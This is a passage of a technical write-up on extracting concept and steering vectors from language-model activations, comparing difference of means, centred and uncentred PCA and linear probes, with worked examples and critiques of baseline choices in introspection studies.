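In a two-dimensional example, the concept changes only the first coordinate of the activations, and the mean difference is $\mu = (3, 0)$. The differences vary from pair to pair, with variance 1 in the first coordinate and either 4 or 16 in the second. Uncentred PCA uses the sum of the covariance and $\mu\mu^\top = \operatorname{diag}(9, 0)$. This sum is $\operatorname{diag}(10, 4)$ in the first case and $\operatorname{diag}(10, 16)$ in the second.

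| $C$ | Difference of means | Centred PCA | Uncentred PCA |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\operatorname{diag}(1, 4)$ | (3, 0) | (0, 1) | (1, 0) |
| $\operatorname{diag}(1, 16)$ | (3, 0) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |

Centred PCA misses the concept in both cases. Uncentred PCA finds it until the variance along the second number reaches 10, and then switches abruptly to a perpendicular direction.

The general condition has the same form. Suppose that $\mu$ is an eigenvector of $C$, and call the variance along it $c_\mu$. Let $\lambda$ be the largest variance in any direction perpendicular to $\mu$. Then

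- centred PCA returns the direction of $\mu$ when $c_\mu > \lambda$
- uncentred PCA returns it when $\|\mu\|^2 + c_\mu > \lambda$

Uncentred PCA recovers the direction of the mean shift only if the shift is long compared with the spread of the differences in their most variable direction, regardless of how many other directions there are.

If $\mu$ is not an eigenvector of $C$, neither version can return its exact direction. Multiplying $\mu$ by the matrix gives

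$$(\mu\mu^\top + C)\mu = \|\mu\|^2\mu + C\mu,$$

and this is a multiple of $\mu$ only if $C\mu$ is one. Let the variances be 1 and 8, and let the two numbers have a covariance of 2. Uncentred PCA then works with

$$\begin{pmatrix} 10 & 2 \\ 2 & 8 \end{pmatrix},$$

whose top eigenvector points along $(1, 0.62)$. Its cosine similarity to $\mu$ is 0.85. The tilt is large here because the two diagonal entries are close. If the second variance is 4 and the covariance is 1.5, the cosine similarity is 0.97.

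The eigenvector equation also shows how uncentred PCA weights the pairs. If $w$ is the answer and $\kappa$ is its eigenvalue, then

$$w = \frac{1}{\kappa N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} (w^\top d_i)\, d_i.$$

This is a weighted sum of the differences, with each weighted in proportion to how far it extends along $w$, whereas the difference of means gives every pair the same weight. It is doubtful that PCA is, as a general rule, less sensitive than the mean to noise in individual pairs, although a comment in the script *train with library* says it is. Noise in the mean shrinks as the number of pairs grows, but $C$ does not shrink, and PCA gives the most weight to pairs with unusually large differences.

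PCA can still steer well. Xu, Mei and colleagues (2025) used their toolkit, EasySteer, to extract vectors from truthful and false answers. On multiple-choice questions about common misconceptions, Llama-3.1-8B scored 50.6% without steering, 62.7% with PCA, 56.8% with the difference of means and 56.7% with a probe. On open-ended answers, the difference of means scored slightly higher than PCA (45.9% against 45.3%). It also scored higher than PCA on both tests in a smaller Qwen model. These scores measure behaviour, so they don't show which vector was closer to a truth direction.

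### Balanced nuisance factors still reach PCA

The additive model connects $\mu$ and $C$ to the prompts. Let $\Delta_{ik}$ be the value of nuisance factor $k$ in the positive prompt of pair $i$ minus its value in the negative prompt. Subtracting the two activations gives

$$d_i = b_c + \sum_k \Delta_{ik}\, b_k + (e_i^+ - e_i^-).$$

The average of $\Delta_{ik}$ over the pairs is the imbalance from the earlier bias formula, and it determines how much of $b_k$ enters $\mu$. The variance of $\Delta_{ik}$ determines how much of $b_k$ enters $C$. A factor can have zero imbalance and still have a large variance, in which case $b_k$ enters $C$ but not $\mu$.

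Suppose that in half of the pairs only the formal prompt starts with a capital, and in the other half only the informal one does. Then $\Delta$ is $+1$ or $-1$ equally often. Its average is 0 and its variance is 1, so apart from noise

$$\mu = b_c, \qquad C = b_f b_f^\top.$$

With the additive effects used earlier, $b_c = (1.5,\ 0,\ -0.5)$ and $b_f = (0,\ 0,\ -1.5)$, the difference of means returns the formality direction exactly. Centred PCA returns the capital-letter direction, $(0, 0, 1)$. Uncentred PCA returns a mixture of the two along $(1,\ 0,\ -1.18)$, which has a cosine similarity of 0.85 to formality. For the difference of means, it is enough that the factor is balanced over the whole set, but PCA requires it to be the same within each pair, so that every $\Delta_{ik}$ is zero.

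The multiple-choice pairs of Panickssery and colleagues can't meet that stricter requirement, because the answer letter differs within every pair. Balancing the letters across pairs removes their effect from $\mu$ but leaves all of it in $C$, which may help explain why PCA performed worse than the difference of means in Im and Li's comparison.

Schouten and Bloem (2025), in *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, show how far down the list of components a concept can be. They paired statements with opposite truth values, such that sometimes the first was true and sometimes the second. The truth effect therefore changes sign from pair to pair and contributes to $C$, so centring does not remove it. They then classified statements as true or false with each of the first five components of the differences in Llama-2-7B. These are the accuracies when they took the activations at the full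 stop:

| Dataset | Component 1 | Component 2 | Component 3 | Component 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish translations | 99% | 51% | 56% | 58% |
| Cities and countries | 51% | 97% | 58% | 46% |
| Amazon reviews | 53% | 92% | 49% | 54% |
| Number comparisons | 56% | 52% | 56% | 94% |

In the last three datasets, something other than truth varied more between the two statements, and the first component alone classified at about chance. At the answer word, one token earlier, the first component reached at least 94% on all four datasets. The prompts were the same, so token position alone can determine whether PCA meets its condition.

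Some methods apply PCA without any contrast. In *SAFE-Dict*, Wen, Yang and colleagues (2026) build a safety filter for robots controlled by vision-language-action models. For each concept, such as "bowl", they generate instructions that all contain it, such as "Pick up the ceramic bowl from the kitchen counter", and take the first principal component of the activations as the concept's direction. They state that these directions are identifiable under standard assumptions of sparse dictionary learning. But the effect of "bowl" is common to all the bowl instructions, so ordinary centred PCA subtracts it and leaves the variation between them, which includes differences between picking up, stacking and wiping. The first component could still be the bowl direction if the strength of "bowl" varied more than anything else, but there is no obvious reason to expect that. The filter reduced the success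 of attacks by over 70%, which supports its use as a filter but does not show what the directions represent.

### Sign flips, midpoints and what the software does

The sign flips that Zou and colleagues apply before PCA look like a way to discard information, but they protect the mean. For any sign $\epsilon_i = \pm 1$,

$$(\epsilon_i d_i)(\epsilon_i d_i)^\top = d_i d_i^\top,$$

so the average of these products is still $\mu\mu^\top + C$. The mean of the flipped differences, which centred PCA then subtracts, is close to zero if half of the signs are positive. Centred PCA on flipped differences is therefore nearly the same as uncentred PCA on the original ones.

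With random signs the equivalence holds on average. Centring removes the product $\bar d \bar d^\top$, where $\bar d$ is the mean of the flipped differences, and the expected value of this product is $(\mu\mu^\top + C)/N$. The expected matrix is thus

$$\left(1 - \frac{1}{N}\right)(\mu\mu^\top + C),$$

which has the same eigenvectors as before. A single run with few pairs can do worse. If the average sign is $\bar\epsilon$, only a share $1 - \bar\epsilon^2$ of $\mu\mu^\top$ survives. With five pairs and independent random signs, all five signs agree in one run out of 16, and then centring removes $\mu$ completely. A four-to-one split leaves 64% of it. Alternating the signs over an even number of pairs avoids the problem.

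Centring each pair on its own midpoint gives the uncentred form exactly. The midpoint of a pair is $(h_i^+ + h_i^-)/2$, and subtracting it leaves $d_i/2$ for the positive and $-d_i/2$ for the negative. The $2N$ resulting vectors have a mean of zero, so further centring changes nothing. Their covariance matrix is

$$\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} 2 \cdot \frac{d_i d_i^\top}{4} = \tfrac14(\mu\mu^\top + C),$$

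and the factor of a quarter does not affect the eigenvectors.

Published code contains both forms, often under the same name:

- Floyed (2024), in *Source code for panda_guard.role.defenses.repe_utils.rep_readers*, adapted the original Representation Engineering code. Its PCA class subtracts the mean of whatever vectors it receives. It computes the uncentred form only if an earlier step has flipped the signs.
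- Beaglehole, Boix-Adserà and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregate and conquer*, multiply each difference by a random sign before PCA, which gives the uncentred form on average.
- The steering-vectors library stacks every difference with its negative, according to the comment in *train with library*. The mean is then exactly zero, so this is the uncentred form.
- Xu and colleagues offer two variants. "Center PCA" uses midpoints and is, despite its name, the uncentred form. "Diff PCA" applies PCA to the raw differences, which gives the centred form in any routine that subtracts the mean by default.
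- The library repeng has an option that fits centred PCA to the raw differences, as bamdad reports in *Two bugs in repeng*. With a constant positive prompt, it returns the leading component of the negatives.

A researcher can check any routine by adding a large constant vector to all the differences. If the answer doesn't change, the routine centres them.

Xu and colleagues choose the sign of the component $v$ by comparing the average projections of the positives and negatives onto it, and they reverse $v$ if the negatives' average is higher. The gap between these two averages is $\mu^\top v / \|v\|$. A gap near zero means the component is almost perpendicular to the mean difference, as with $(0, 1)$ in the example above, so noise determines the sign. Printing this gap takes almost no computation and would reveal many failures of centred PCA.

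Even after the form of PCA is chosen, the numerical routine matters when the two largest eigenvalues are close, because small errors can then rotate the top eigenvector a long way. bamdad found that repeng used an approximate, randomised algorithm without fixing its random seed. For weak or abstract concepts, identical inputs gave vectors with cosine similarities of only 0.52 to 0.90 between runs. Switching to the exact algorithm removes this variation, but the result would still be sensitive to the choice of pairs when the eigenvalues are close.

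### What a linear probe computes

A linear probe uses a third quantity, the within-class covariance matrix $\Sigma$. This matrix describes how activations vary among the positives and among the negatives, around the mean of each class. Assume that both classes have a normal distribution with the same $\Sigma$ and with means $m_+$ and $m_-$, so that $\mu = m_+ - m_-$. For equally common classes, the log odds that an activation $h$ is positive are

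$$-\tfrac12 (h - m_+)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (h - m_+) + \tfrac12 (h - m_-)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (h - m_-).$$

The terms that are quadratic in $h$ cancel, and what remains is

$$\mu^\top \Sigma^{-1} h + \text{constant}.$$

This has exactly the form of a linear probe, $\theta^\top h$ plus a constant, with

$$\theta = \Sigma^{-1}\mu.$$

Statisticians call this the linear discriminant direction. Marks and Tegmark (2023) prove in *The Geometry of Truth* that logistic regression recovers the same direction under these assumptions with infinite data.

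For a numerical case, keep $\mu = (3, 0)$ and let both numbers have variance 1 within each class, with a correlation of 0.8. Then

$$\Sigma^{-1}\mu = \frac{1}{0.36}\begin{pmatrix} 1 & -0.8 \\ -0.8 & 1 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 3 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 8.33 \\ -6.67 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The probe points along $(1, -0.8)$, which has a cosine similarity of $1/\sqrt{1.64} = 0.78$ with $\mu$. It puts a large negative weight on the second coordinate, even though the concept does not change that coordinate.

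That weight improves the classification because the second number is correlated with the noise in the first, even though it contains no information about the concept. Subtracting 0.8 times the second number reduces the noise variance from 1 to 0.36. The class means remain 3 apart, so the separation increases from 3 standard deviations to 5, and accuracy rises from 93.3% to 99.4%.

$\Sigma$ is not the same matrix as $C$, because $C$ depends on which positive goes with which negative. If $\Gamma$ is the covariance between a positive activation and its partner, then

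$$C = 2\Sigma - \Gamma - \Gamma^\top.$$

Well-matched prompts share a topic, so $\Gamma$ is large and $C$ is small. In an example where the two numbers are again uncorrelated, the second number is the sum of a topic part with variance 6, which partners share, and an individual part with variance 2. The topic part cancels within a matched pair, so the difference has variance $2 + 2 = 4$. If the negatives are shuffled, the topic part no longer cancels and the variance rises to $2 \times (6 + 2) = 16$. With a variance of 1 for the first number's difference, these are the two matrices from the PCA example. Shuffling therefore changes the result of uncentred PCA from $(1, 0)$ to $(0, 1)$.

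The shuffle doesn't change the difference of means or the probe, since neither uses the pairing. Ignoring the pairing doesn't harm the difference of means, because the topics still balance. But all the topic variation in $\Sigma$ affects the probe, even when the pairs match perfectly.

### Separating two classes and moving one onto the other

Schouten and Bloem distinguish a separating direction $n$ from a translating direction $t$. A classifier needs $n$, which puts the members of each pair on opposite sides of a boundary. Steering needs $t$, because a shift along it turns the activation of the negative prompt into that of the positive one, so that $h_i^+ = h_i^- + \alpha_i t$ for some number $\alpha_i$. The two directions agree when all other variation is perpendicular to $t$. When another feature has a direction oblique to $t$, the best boundary tilts to reduce that feature's effect on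 the scores, so $n$ and $t$ point in different directions.

Haufe and colleagues drew the same distinction for brain recordings in 2014. A filter is a set of weights for reading a signal out of many sensors, and a pattern describes how the signal shows up in those sensors. A sensor that picks up only background noise can have a large weight in the filter and none in the pattern. Researchers can convert one into the other by multiplying by the covariance of the data, and for the linear discriminant this gives

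$$\Sigma\theta = \Sigma\Sigma^{-1}\mu = \mu.$$

The pattern that belongs to the ideal probe is therefore the difference of means, which the researcher could have computed without fitting a probe.

Marks and Tegmark's "mass-mean" probe uses $\mu$ as its candidate for the truth direction, but when they classify new data from the same distribution, they apply the covariance correction and score activations with $\mu^\top\Sigma^{-1}h$. The correction can be seen as whitening, a change of coordinates after which every coordinate has variance 1 and no two are correlated. The separating and translating directions are the same in the whitened coordinates and differ only after the return to the original ones.

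Marks and Tegmark also tested the directions as interventions. The training statements had the form "The city of Sevastopol is in Ukraine", and half of them were false. They shifted the activations of statements about Spanish words along each direction and measured how the model's TRUE and FALSE labels changed. A score of 0 means no effect, and 1 means the model labelled false statements as true with as much confidence as it labels true ones.

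| Model and change | Logistic regression | Difference of means |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B, false to true | 0.13 | 0.77 |
| Llama 2 13B, true to false | 0.19 | 0.90 |
| Llama 2 70B, false to true | 0.55 | 0.58 |
| Llama 2 70B, true to false | 0.99 | 0.89 |

The two kinds of probe classified the Spanish statements about equally well, so the gap in the smaller model must come from something accuracy does not measure. The way Marks and Tegmark set the steering strength may explain it. They scaled each vector so that adding it raised the probe's score for the average false statement to that of the average true one. In the example with a correlation of 0.8, this rule scales the probe's vector to $(1.83, -1.46)$. Adding this vector to the average negative activation gives it the probe score of an average positive, but moves it only 61% of the way along the concept and also shifts it in a direction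 the concept does not use. In general, the share of the distance covered is the squared cosine similarity between the probe and $\mu$.

The mean vector's high scores don't show that it represents only truth. A mean vector computed from text with likely and unlikely endings, unrelated to truth, scored 0.70 on the false-to-true test in the 13B model. Marks and Tegmark suggest this is because true statements in the test set also tended to be more probable (correlation 0.95).

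Beaglehole and colleagues illustrate the geometry with two elongated classes that a straight line separates easily, although the direction that separates them differs from the direction that maps one class onto the other. They find it surprising that directions learned by classification steer as well as they do, for example from English to Chinese, and they call the link between detection and steering an open question. Regularisation may partly explain why directions from linear probes steer well.

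### More numbers than prompts

The formula $\Sigma^{-1}\mu$ requires an invertible covariance matrix. Activations in current models have thousands of dimensions, while a set of contrast pairs often has a few hundred prompts. With $n$ prompts in two classes, the estimated $\Sigma$ has variance in at most $n - 2$ directions and zero variance in all the others, so it has no inverse.

Infinitely many boundaries then separate the training prompts perfectly, unless some prompts have coinciding or specially aligned activations. Adding to $\theta$ any vector perpendicular to all the training activations leaves every prediction on them unchanged. Logistic regression without a penalty has no best solution, because making a perfectly separating $\theta$ longer always reduces the loss. Marks and Tegmark note that the direction of $\theta$ still converges to the maximum-margin separator, the boundary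 that stays as far as possible from the nearest prompts. Only the few prompts closest to the boundary determine this direction.

In practice, researchers add a regulariser, usually a penalty on the squared length of $\theta$. For ridge regression on the class labels, with equally large classes, the penalised direction is

$$\theta_\lambda \propto (\Sigma + \lambda I)^{-1}\mu,$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. In the example with a correlation of 0.8, it points along $(1,\ -0.8/(1+\lambda))$:

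| $\lambda$ | Direction | Cosine similarity to $\mu$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, −0.80) | 0.78 |
| 1 | (1, −0.40) | 0.93 |
| 10 | (1, −0.07) | 0.997 |

As the penalty grows, the probe's direction approaches that of the difference of means. Penalised logistic regression has the same limit when the classes are equally large. Two researchers who report "the probe direction" from the same prompts may therefore have quite different vectors because they used different penalties, which neither chose with steering in mind. Beaglehole and colleagues tried 11 penalties from 0 to 10,000 for their linear regression probes and chose between them using held-out prompts. This is a sensible way to get an accurate classifier, but the penalty that classifies best may not give the best estimate of the shift.

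In *Steering Awareness*, Fonseca Rivera and Africa (2025) compared several extractors with the difference of means, using vectors from one prompt about a concept and 152 baseline words. Cosine similarity to the difference-of-means vector was 0.86 for logistic regression, 0.80 for a support vector machine (a maximum-margin classifier) and 0.70 for ridge regression, but only 0.24 for linear discriminant analysis, the method built directly on $\Sigma^{-1}\mu$. This fits the formula, although a single positive prompt is a poor basis for estimating how positives vary.

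### Conditions for recovering the target

In the table, the target is $b_c$ under the additive model. "Balanced" means that the contributions of all nuisance factors to $\mu$ cancel, so $\mu = b_c$ in expectation. When PCA recovers the target, it does so only up to sign.

| Extractor | Quantity used | Condition for recovering the target's direction |
|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | $\mu$ | Balanced pairs |
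| Uncentred PCA, including flipped signs and midpoints | $\mu\mu^\top + C$ | Balanced pairs, $\mu$ is an eigenvector of $C$, and $\lVert\mu\rVert^2$ plus the variance along $\mu$ exceeds the variance in every perpendicular direction |
| Centred PCA | $C$ | The concept's strength varies between pairs, and its direction is the top eigenvector of $C$ |
| Linear probe with many prompts and little penalty | $\Sigma^{-1}\mu$ | Balanced pairs, and $\mu$ is an eigenvector of $\Sigma$ |
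| Linear probe with a heavy penalty | approximately $\mu$ | Balanced pairs and equally large classes |

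## One fixed prompt against many baselines

Studies of introspection, which ask whether a language model can report on its own internal states, mostly build their vectors with a fixed anchor. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) added a vector for a concept such as "oceans" to a Claude model's activations, told the model that a researcher might have injected a "thought", and asked whether it detected one and what it was about. At the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 detected the injection and named the right concept in about 20% of trials. In 100 trials without an injection, the production models never reported one.

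Such experiments need vectors for many concepts. Lindsey began with pairs of contrasting prompts but found it difficult to produce more of them in a controlled way, because different models may represent different concepts, at different tokens, in response to the same text. The main experiments use a simpler recipe:

1. Give the model the prompt "Tell me about oceans." and record the activation at the last token before its reply.
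2. Do the same for 100 baseline words, such as "desks", "honey" and "justice", and average the activations.
3. Subtract the average from the activation for "oceans".

These amount to 100 contrast pairs with the same positive: oceans–desks, oceans–honey and so on. The baseline average can be reused, so each further concept needs only one short prompt. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, made vectors for 821 concepts in two large open models in much the same way, and *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) used 500 concepts in Gemma 3 27B. *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (2026) puts the word into "Here is a word:" and subtracts the average over 99 baseline words. (Lindsey's list has "butterflies" twice, so it also contains 99 different words.) Outside introspection research, *Representations of Text and Images Align From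 Layer One* (2026) represents a word by its activation minus the mean over 100 others.

### What the mean difference contains

Let $h_c$ be the activation for the concept word and $h_1, \dots, h_n$ the activations for the baseline words, with mean $\bar h$. Since every pair has the same positive, $d_i = h_c - h_i$, and the difference of means is

$$\mu = h_c - \bar h.$$

To see what is in it, write the activation for any word $w$ as $h_w = b_0 + t_w + e_w$. Here $b_0$ comes from the sentence around the word, $t_w$ from the concept that the word expresses, and $e_w$ from everything else about that one prompt. Then

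$$\mu = (t_c - \bar t) + (e_c - \bar e).$$

The sentence the prompts share cancels out, which is the scheme's main advantage over a carelessly chosen anchor such as "hey, what's up?". The first bracket is the concept relative to the average concept in the list. The second contains whatever else distinguishes this prompt, such as the word's length in tokens, how common it is, its other meanings, and the kind of answer the model is about to give.

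Of the 100 words in Lindsey's list, 68 are plural and 32 are singular. Under the bias formula for the difference of means, the vector for "oceans" therefore contains $1 - 0.68 = 0.32$ times the plural direction, and the vector for "poetry" contains $-0.68$ times it. A researcher could try to estimate the plural direction from the baseline words and correct for it, but almost all the singular words are uncountable, like "honey" and "justice", so the estimate would mix number with countability. If only the anchor has some property, no correction is possible from the baselines, because the property and the concept have the same column in the design matrix and are fully aliased.

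Adding baseline words doesn't reduce the anchor's own error either. Suppose that $e_w$ has variance $\sigma^2$ in each number of the activation and is independent between prompts. Then each number in $\mu$ has variance

$$\sigma^2\left(1 + \frac{1}{n}\right).$$

The variance is $1.1\sigma^2$ with 10 baseline words and $1.01\sigma^2$ with 100, and it would stay above $\sigma^2$ even if every other word in the dictionary were a baseline. With 100 baselines, 99% of the variance comes from the anchor.

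This variance is across the prompts that the researcher could have written instead of "Tell me about oceans," such as "What do you know about the sea?" A researcher can't estimate the anchor's error from a single anchor, because running the model on it again gives the same activation, and the spread among the baselines includes real differences between their concepts.

### Centred PCA never sees the concept

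Centred PCA first subtracts $\mu$ from every difference, which here leaves

$$d_i - \mu = (h_c - h_i) - (h_c - \bar h) = -(h_i - \bar h).$$

The anchor has disappeared. $C$ is simply the covariance matrix of the baseline activations, and centred PCA returns their leading component.

Suppose the anchor's activation is $(3, 1)$, where the concept contributes the 3 and a quirk of the prompt contributes the 1. Let the baselines be $(0, 4)$, $(0, -4)$, $(1, 0)$ and $(-1, 0)$, whose mean is $(0, 0)$. The four differences are $(3, -3)$, $(3, 5)$, $(2, 1)$ and $(4, 1)$. Their mean is $(3, 1)$, so the difference of means returns both the concept and the quirk. Their covariance matrix is $\operatorname{diag}(0.5, 8)$, so centred PCA returns $(0, 1)$, as it would for any other anchor.

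This is the fault that bamdad reported in repeng issue 77. With "Tell me about oceans." as the constant positive, the vector from the library's `pca_diff` option had an absolute cosine similarity of 1.000 to the baselines' leading component at every layer. The derivation shows that this must happen for any model and any concept. The report covers only pairs with a constant positive, not repeng's usual pairs, in which the positives vary.

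A study with 50 concepts and one baseline list would produce the same vector 50 times, up to sign. The repetition should be easy to notice, but repeng's unseeded random algorithm could hide it by making the copies slightly different. bamdad mainly worries that a concept-blind vector would produce false null results, but it could also produce false positives. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, the leading component of 500 concept vectors explained 18.4% of their variance and had a cosine similarity of 0.97 to the direction between the concepts that Gemma often detected and those it usually missed. When the experimenters gave often-detected concepts the position of a usually missed one along that direction, detection fell from 66% to 39%. If baseline words vary along a similar direction, injecting their leading component might well change how often the model reports a "thought", even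 though the vector contains no information about the concept.

Uncentred PCA keeps the anchor because it works with $\mu\mu^\top + C$. In the small example, it returns a vector along $(1, 0.92)$, which has a cosine similarity of 0.91 to the mean difference. The match should usually be closer with real words. If the anchor is about as far from the baseline mean as the baseline words are, $\|\mu\|^2$ is about equal to their total variance over all directions. A leading component with 18.4% of that total would then be much too small to dominate. The difference of means is still simpler here because it doesn't require checking this condition.

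### Why a repeatability of 0.98 proves so little

bamdad also split the baseline list in two and computed a vector from each half. The two `pca_diff` vectors had a cosine similarity of only about 0.1 to 0.4, against about 0.98 for the difference of means. The low numbers are damning, since centred PCA did not even find a stable property of the baseline words. But the high one is much weaker evidence in favour of the difference of means than it looks.

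If the halves have baseline means $\bar h_1$ and $\bar h_2$, the two vectors are $h_c - \bar h_1$ and $h_c - \bar h_2$. They share the anchor $h_c$, so both contain all of $e_c$, which raises their similarity just as the concept does. With $m$ words in each half, and an anchor at a typical distance from the other words, the expected similarity is about $m/(m+1)$. For halves of 50 words, as in a list like Lindsey's, that is 0.98. The researcher would get about the same value for "xylophones", or for an unrecognizable misspelling, if its activation was as far from the mean as an ordinary word's. The test can therefore show that there are enough baseline words, but not that the vector represents oceans or that another prompt about oceans would give a similar one.

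Averaging over repeated runs has the same limit. *Latent Introspection* (2026) reports averages over nine concepts and ten random seeds of the vector training. This evens out differences between the runs, but any artifact shared by all ten runs remains in the average.

### What changes with another baseline list

If the researcher replaces the list $B$ with another list $B'$, the vector for concept $c$ changes from $h_c - \bar h_B$ to

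$$h_c - \bar h_{B'} = (h_c - \bar h_B) + s, \qquad s = \bar h_B - \bar h_{B'}.$$

The shift $s$ doesn't depend on $c$, so every concept vector moves by the same amount. It therefore cancels when the researcher subtracts one concept vector from another:

$$(h_c - \bar h_B) - (h_k - \bar h_B) = h_c - h_k.$$

Subtracting the vector for "deserts" from the vector for "oceans" cancels the baseline, so the difference is the same for any baseline list. It still contains the quirks of both anchors, with a variance of $2\sigma^2$. The cancellation is exact only for the raw vectors. *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* scales each vector to length 1, which leaves a little of the baseline in the difference unless the two raw vectors were equally long.

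Introspection experiments usually inject single vectors, which do depend on the baseline list. A model that reports an injected thought about oceans might therefore not report it if the vector were computed with another list, and some of the effect may come from the list rather than the word.

Swapping one random list of common nouns for another would probably change little. By the argument used for the split halves, vectors from two separate lists of 100 words should have a cosine similarity of about 0.99. Vectors from longer lists would be even more similar, but only if both lists come from the same population of words, because the mean over nouns and the mean over verbs converge to different points.

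The 500 vectors in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* suggest that its list of baseline nouns was a reasonable centre for the concepts tested. If a baseline mean is off-centre for a set of concepts, all their vectors share a component, which raises their average cosine similarity to one another. The measured average was 0.032, while sampling error in the mean of 100 baseline words would by itself produce about 0.01. The list was therefore somewhat mismatched to the concepts, but the shared component made up only about 3% of the vectors' squared length.

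The same study also took pairs of concepts that Gemma often detected and injected the difference between their vectors, $A - B$ in some trials and $B - A$ in others. The baseline mean cancels in these differences. Both directions still triggered detection in 23.3% of the pairs, so detection can't be entirely an artefact of the baseline list.

I would worry more about comparisons between categories of words.

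Lindsey also made 50 vectors for each of five categories (famous people, countries, concrete nouns, abstract nouns and verbs), and Opus 4.1 did best on abstract nouns such as "justice" and "betrayal". If all five categories used the same baseline list, which was mostly concrete nouns, then the abstract-noun vectors all shared a component separating abstract from concrete words. That component may account for part of the advantage. Repeating the comparison with baseline words from each category would show whether it does.

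Detection is weak evidence about what a vector contains. Lindsey found that concept vectors with their signs reversed triggered detection about as well as the originals at a suitable strength. A reversed vector is the list's average minus one word, which has no obvious meaning, and the words the model claimed to notice had no discernible pattern. Lederman and Mahowald argue that models detect an anomaly without reliable access to its content. When their Qwen model noticed an injection but named a specific wrong concept, it said "apple" 74.8% of the time. Correct naming is better evidence that the concept is in the vector, but it doesn't show what else is there, and Lindsey acknowledges that the vectors may carry unintended meanings.

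### A classifier with one positive example

A linear probe needs the covariance within each class, but a single positive has no spread. The estimate of $\Sigma$ therefore comes entirely from the baselines, and the linear discriminant direction becomes

$$\theta = \Sigma_B^{-1}(h_c - \bar h).$$

Computer vision researchers have used this shortcut deliberately. *Dense Semantic Correspondence where Every Pixel is a Classifier* (2015) explains that, when positives are scarce, the covariance of the negatives can replace the joint covariance and be reused for every positive class. Computing a new classifier then takes one subtraction and one matrix multiplication.

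A maximum-margin classifier also has a simple form here. Its direction runs between the closest points of the two classes, where each class includes all weighted averages of its members. One class is a single point, so

$$\theta \propto h_c - \sum_{i=1}^{n} \alpha_i h_i,$$

with weights $\alpha_i$ that are at least zero and add up to one. The classifier replaces the plain baseline mean with a weighted one that can favour the baselines most similar to the anchor. For "oceans", these might be "rivers", "estuaries" and "whirlpools", all of which are in Lindsey's list. The vector would then contain less of what all bodies of water have in common and more of what separates oceans from rivers.

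Both formulas include all of $h_c$, along with its error $e_c$. This is fine if the aim is to find things that resemble one example. *Unsupervised Feature Learning for Writer Identification and Writer Retrieval* (2017) trains a classifier on one handwriting sample against many samples by other writers, so the peculiarities of that sample are useful. *Mid-level Representation for Visual Recognition* (2015) describes object detectors of this kind, with one classifier for a jumping horse and another for a horse's head. Neither is a classifier for horses in general, and a vector from one prompt about oceans likewise doesn't represent oceans in general.

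### Several anchors for each concept

To fix this, the researcher can write several anchors and put them into several templates. For "oceans", the anchors might be "oceans", "the sea" and "the Atlantic and the Pacific", and the templates "Tell me about …", "Write a short poem about …" and "What do you know about …?". The baseline words go into the same templates. Within each template, the researcher subtracts the baseline mean from the anchor mean, which cancels the template's effect, and then averages the differences across templates.

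To see why both the wording and the template should vary, split the anchor's variance $\sigma^2$ into three parts. The part $\sigma_w^2$ belongs to the wording in every template, $\sigma_t^2$ to the way a template changes the concept's effect for every wording, and $\sigma_x^2$ to the particular combination. With $J$ wordings and $K$ templates, and leaving out the small contribution of the baselines, the variance is

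$$\frac{\sigma_w^2}{J} + \frac{\sigma_t^2}{K} + \frac{\sigma_x^2}{JK}.$$

If the three parts are equal, the results are as follows:

| Wordings | Templates | Anchor prompts | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | $1.00\,\sigma^2$ |
| 10 | 1 | 10 | $0.40\,\sigma^2$ |
| 1 | 10 | 10 | $0.40\,\sigma^2$ |
| 3 | 3 | 9 | $0.26\,\sigma^2$ |
| 5 | 4 | 20 | $0.17\,\sigma^2$ |

If wording and template contribute equally to the error, nine prompts that combine three wordings with three templates do better than ten prompts that vary only one of the two. Whatever their shares, adding templates does not reduce the error from using a single wording.

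Some published recipes vary only part of the prompt. vgel's *Small Models Can Introspect, Too* pairs "Please talk about cat." with "Please talk about anything.", appends the same short text fragment to both prompts, and repeats this with many fragments. The fragments' own effects cancel within each pair, and averaging over fragments reduces context-dependent error. But the concept always appears in the same wording, and the only baseline word is "anything", so the vector also contains whatever separates a specific noun from an indefinite pronoun.

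*Detecting the Disturbance* (Hahami, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) uses two kinds of vector. The first is a single concept prompt minus the mean of 50 baseline words. The second is the mean of 20 sentences that express a concept minus the mean of 20 that express a contrasting one. If each prompt, word or sentence has an independent error with variance $\sigma^2$, the first vector has variance $1.02\sigma^2$ and the second $0.10\sigma^2$. But the second estimates a different direction, because its negatives express a concept of their own. A language model also wrote additional sentences from a few examples, so any stylistic habit that appears only in the positive sentences would remain after averaging.

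The extra prompts take little compute. For the 821 concepts of Lederman and Mahowald and a baseline list of 100 words, three wordings and three templates would take 7,689 short prompts, with no text generation. The main experiment on Qwen alone had 61,575 injection trials, each with a generated answer. Several anchors also allow a more useful repeatability test. The researcher can compute one vector from "oceans" and another from "the sea", using different templates and baseline words, and compare the two. They can be very similar only if the prompts have something in common beyond a shared anchor.

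## Matched pairs that differ in one thing

A fixed anchor prompt can't match the topic of every prompt it is paired with, and its own peculiarities stay in the vector. In matched pairs, each positive has its own negative on the same topic. For example, "Could you please send the invoice?" is paired with "can u send the invoice".

### What cancels and what stays

Let $p_i$ be the effect of everything the two texts in pair $i$ have in common, such as topic, length or template. Let $q$ be the effect of anything that changes along with the concept in every pair. Under the additive model,

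$$h_i^+ = b_0 + p_i + b_c + q + e_i^+, \qquad h_i^- = b_0 + p_i + e_i^-,$$

and subtracting gives

$$d_i = b_c + q + (e_i^+ - e_i^-).$$

The shared part $p_i$ cancels in every pair, however large it is. The researcher doesn't have to record it or even know that it exists, whereas regression can correct only for recorded properties.

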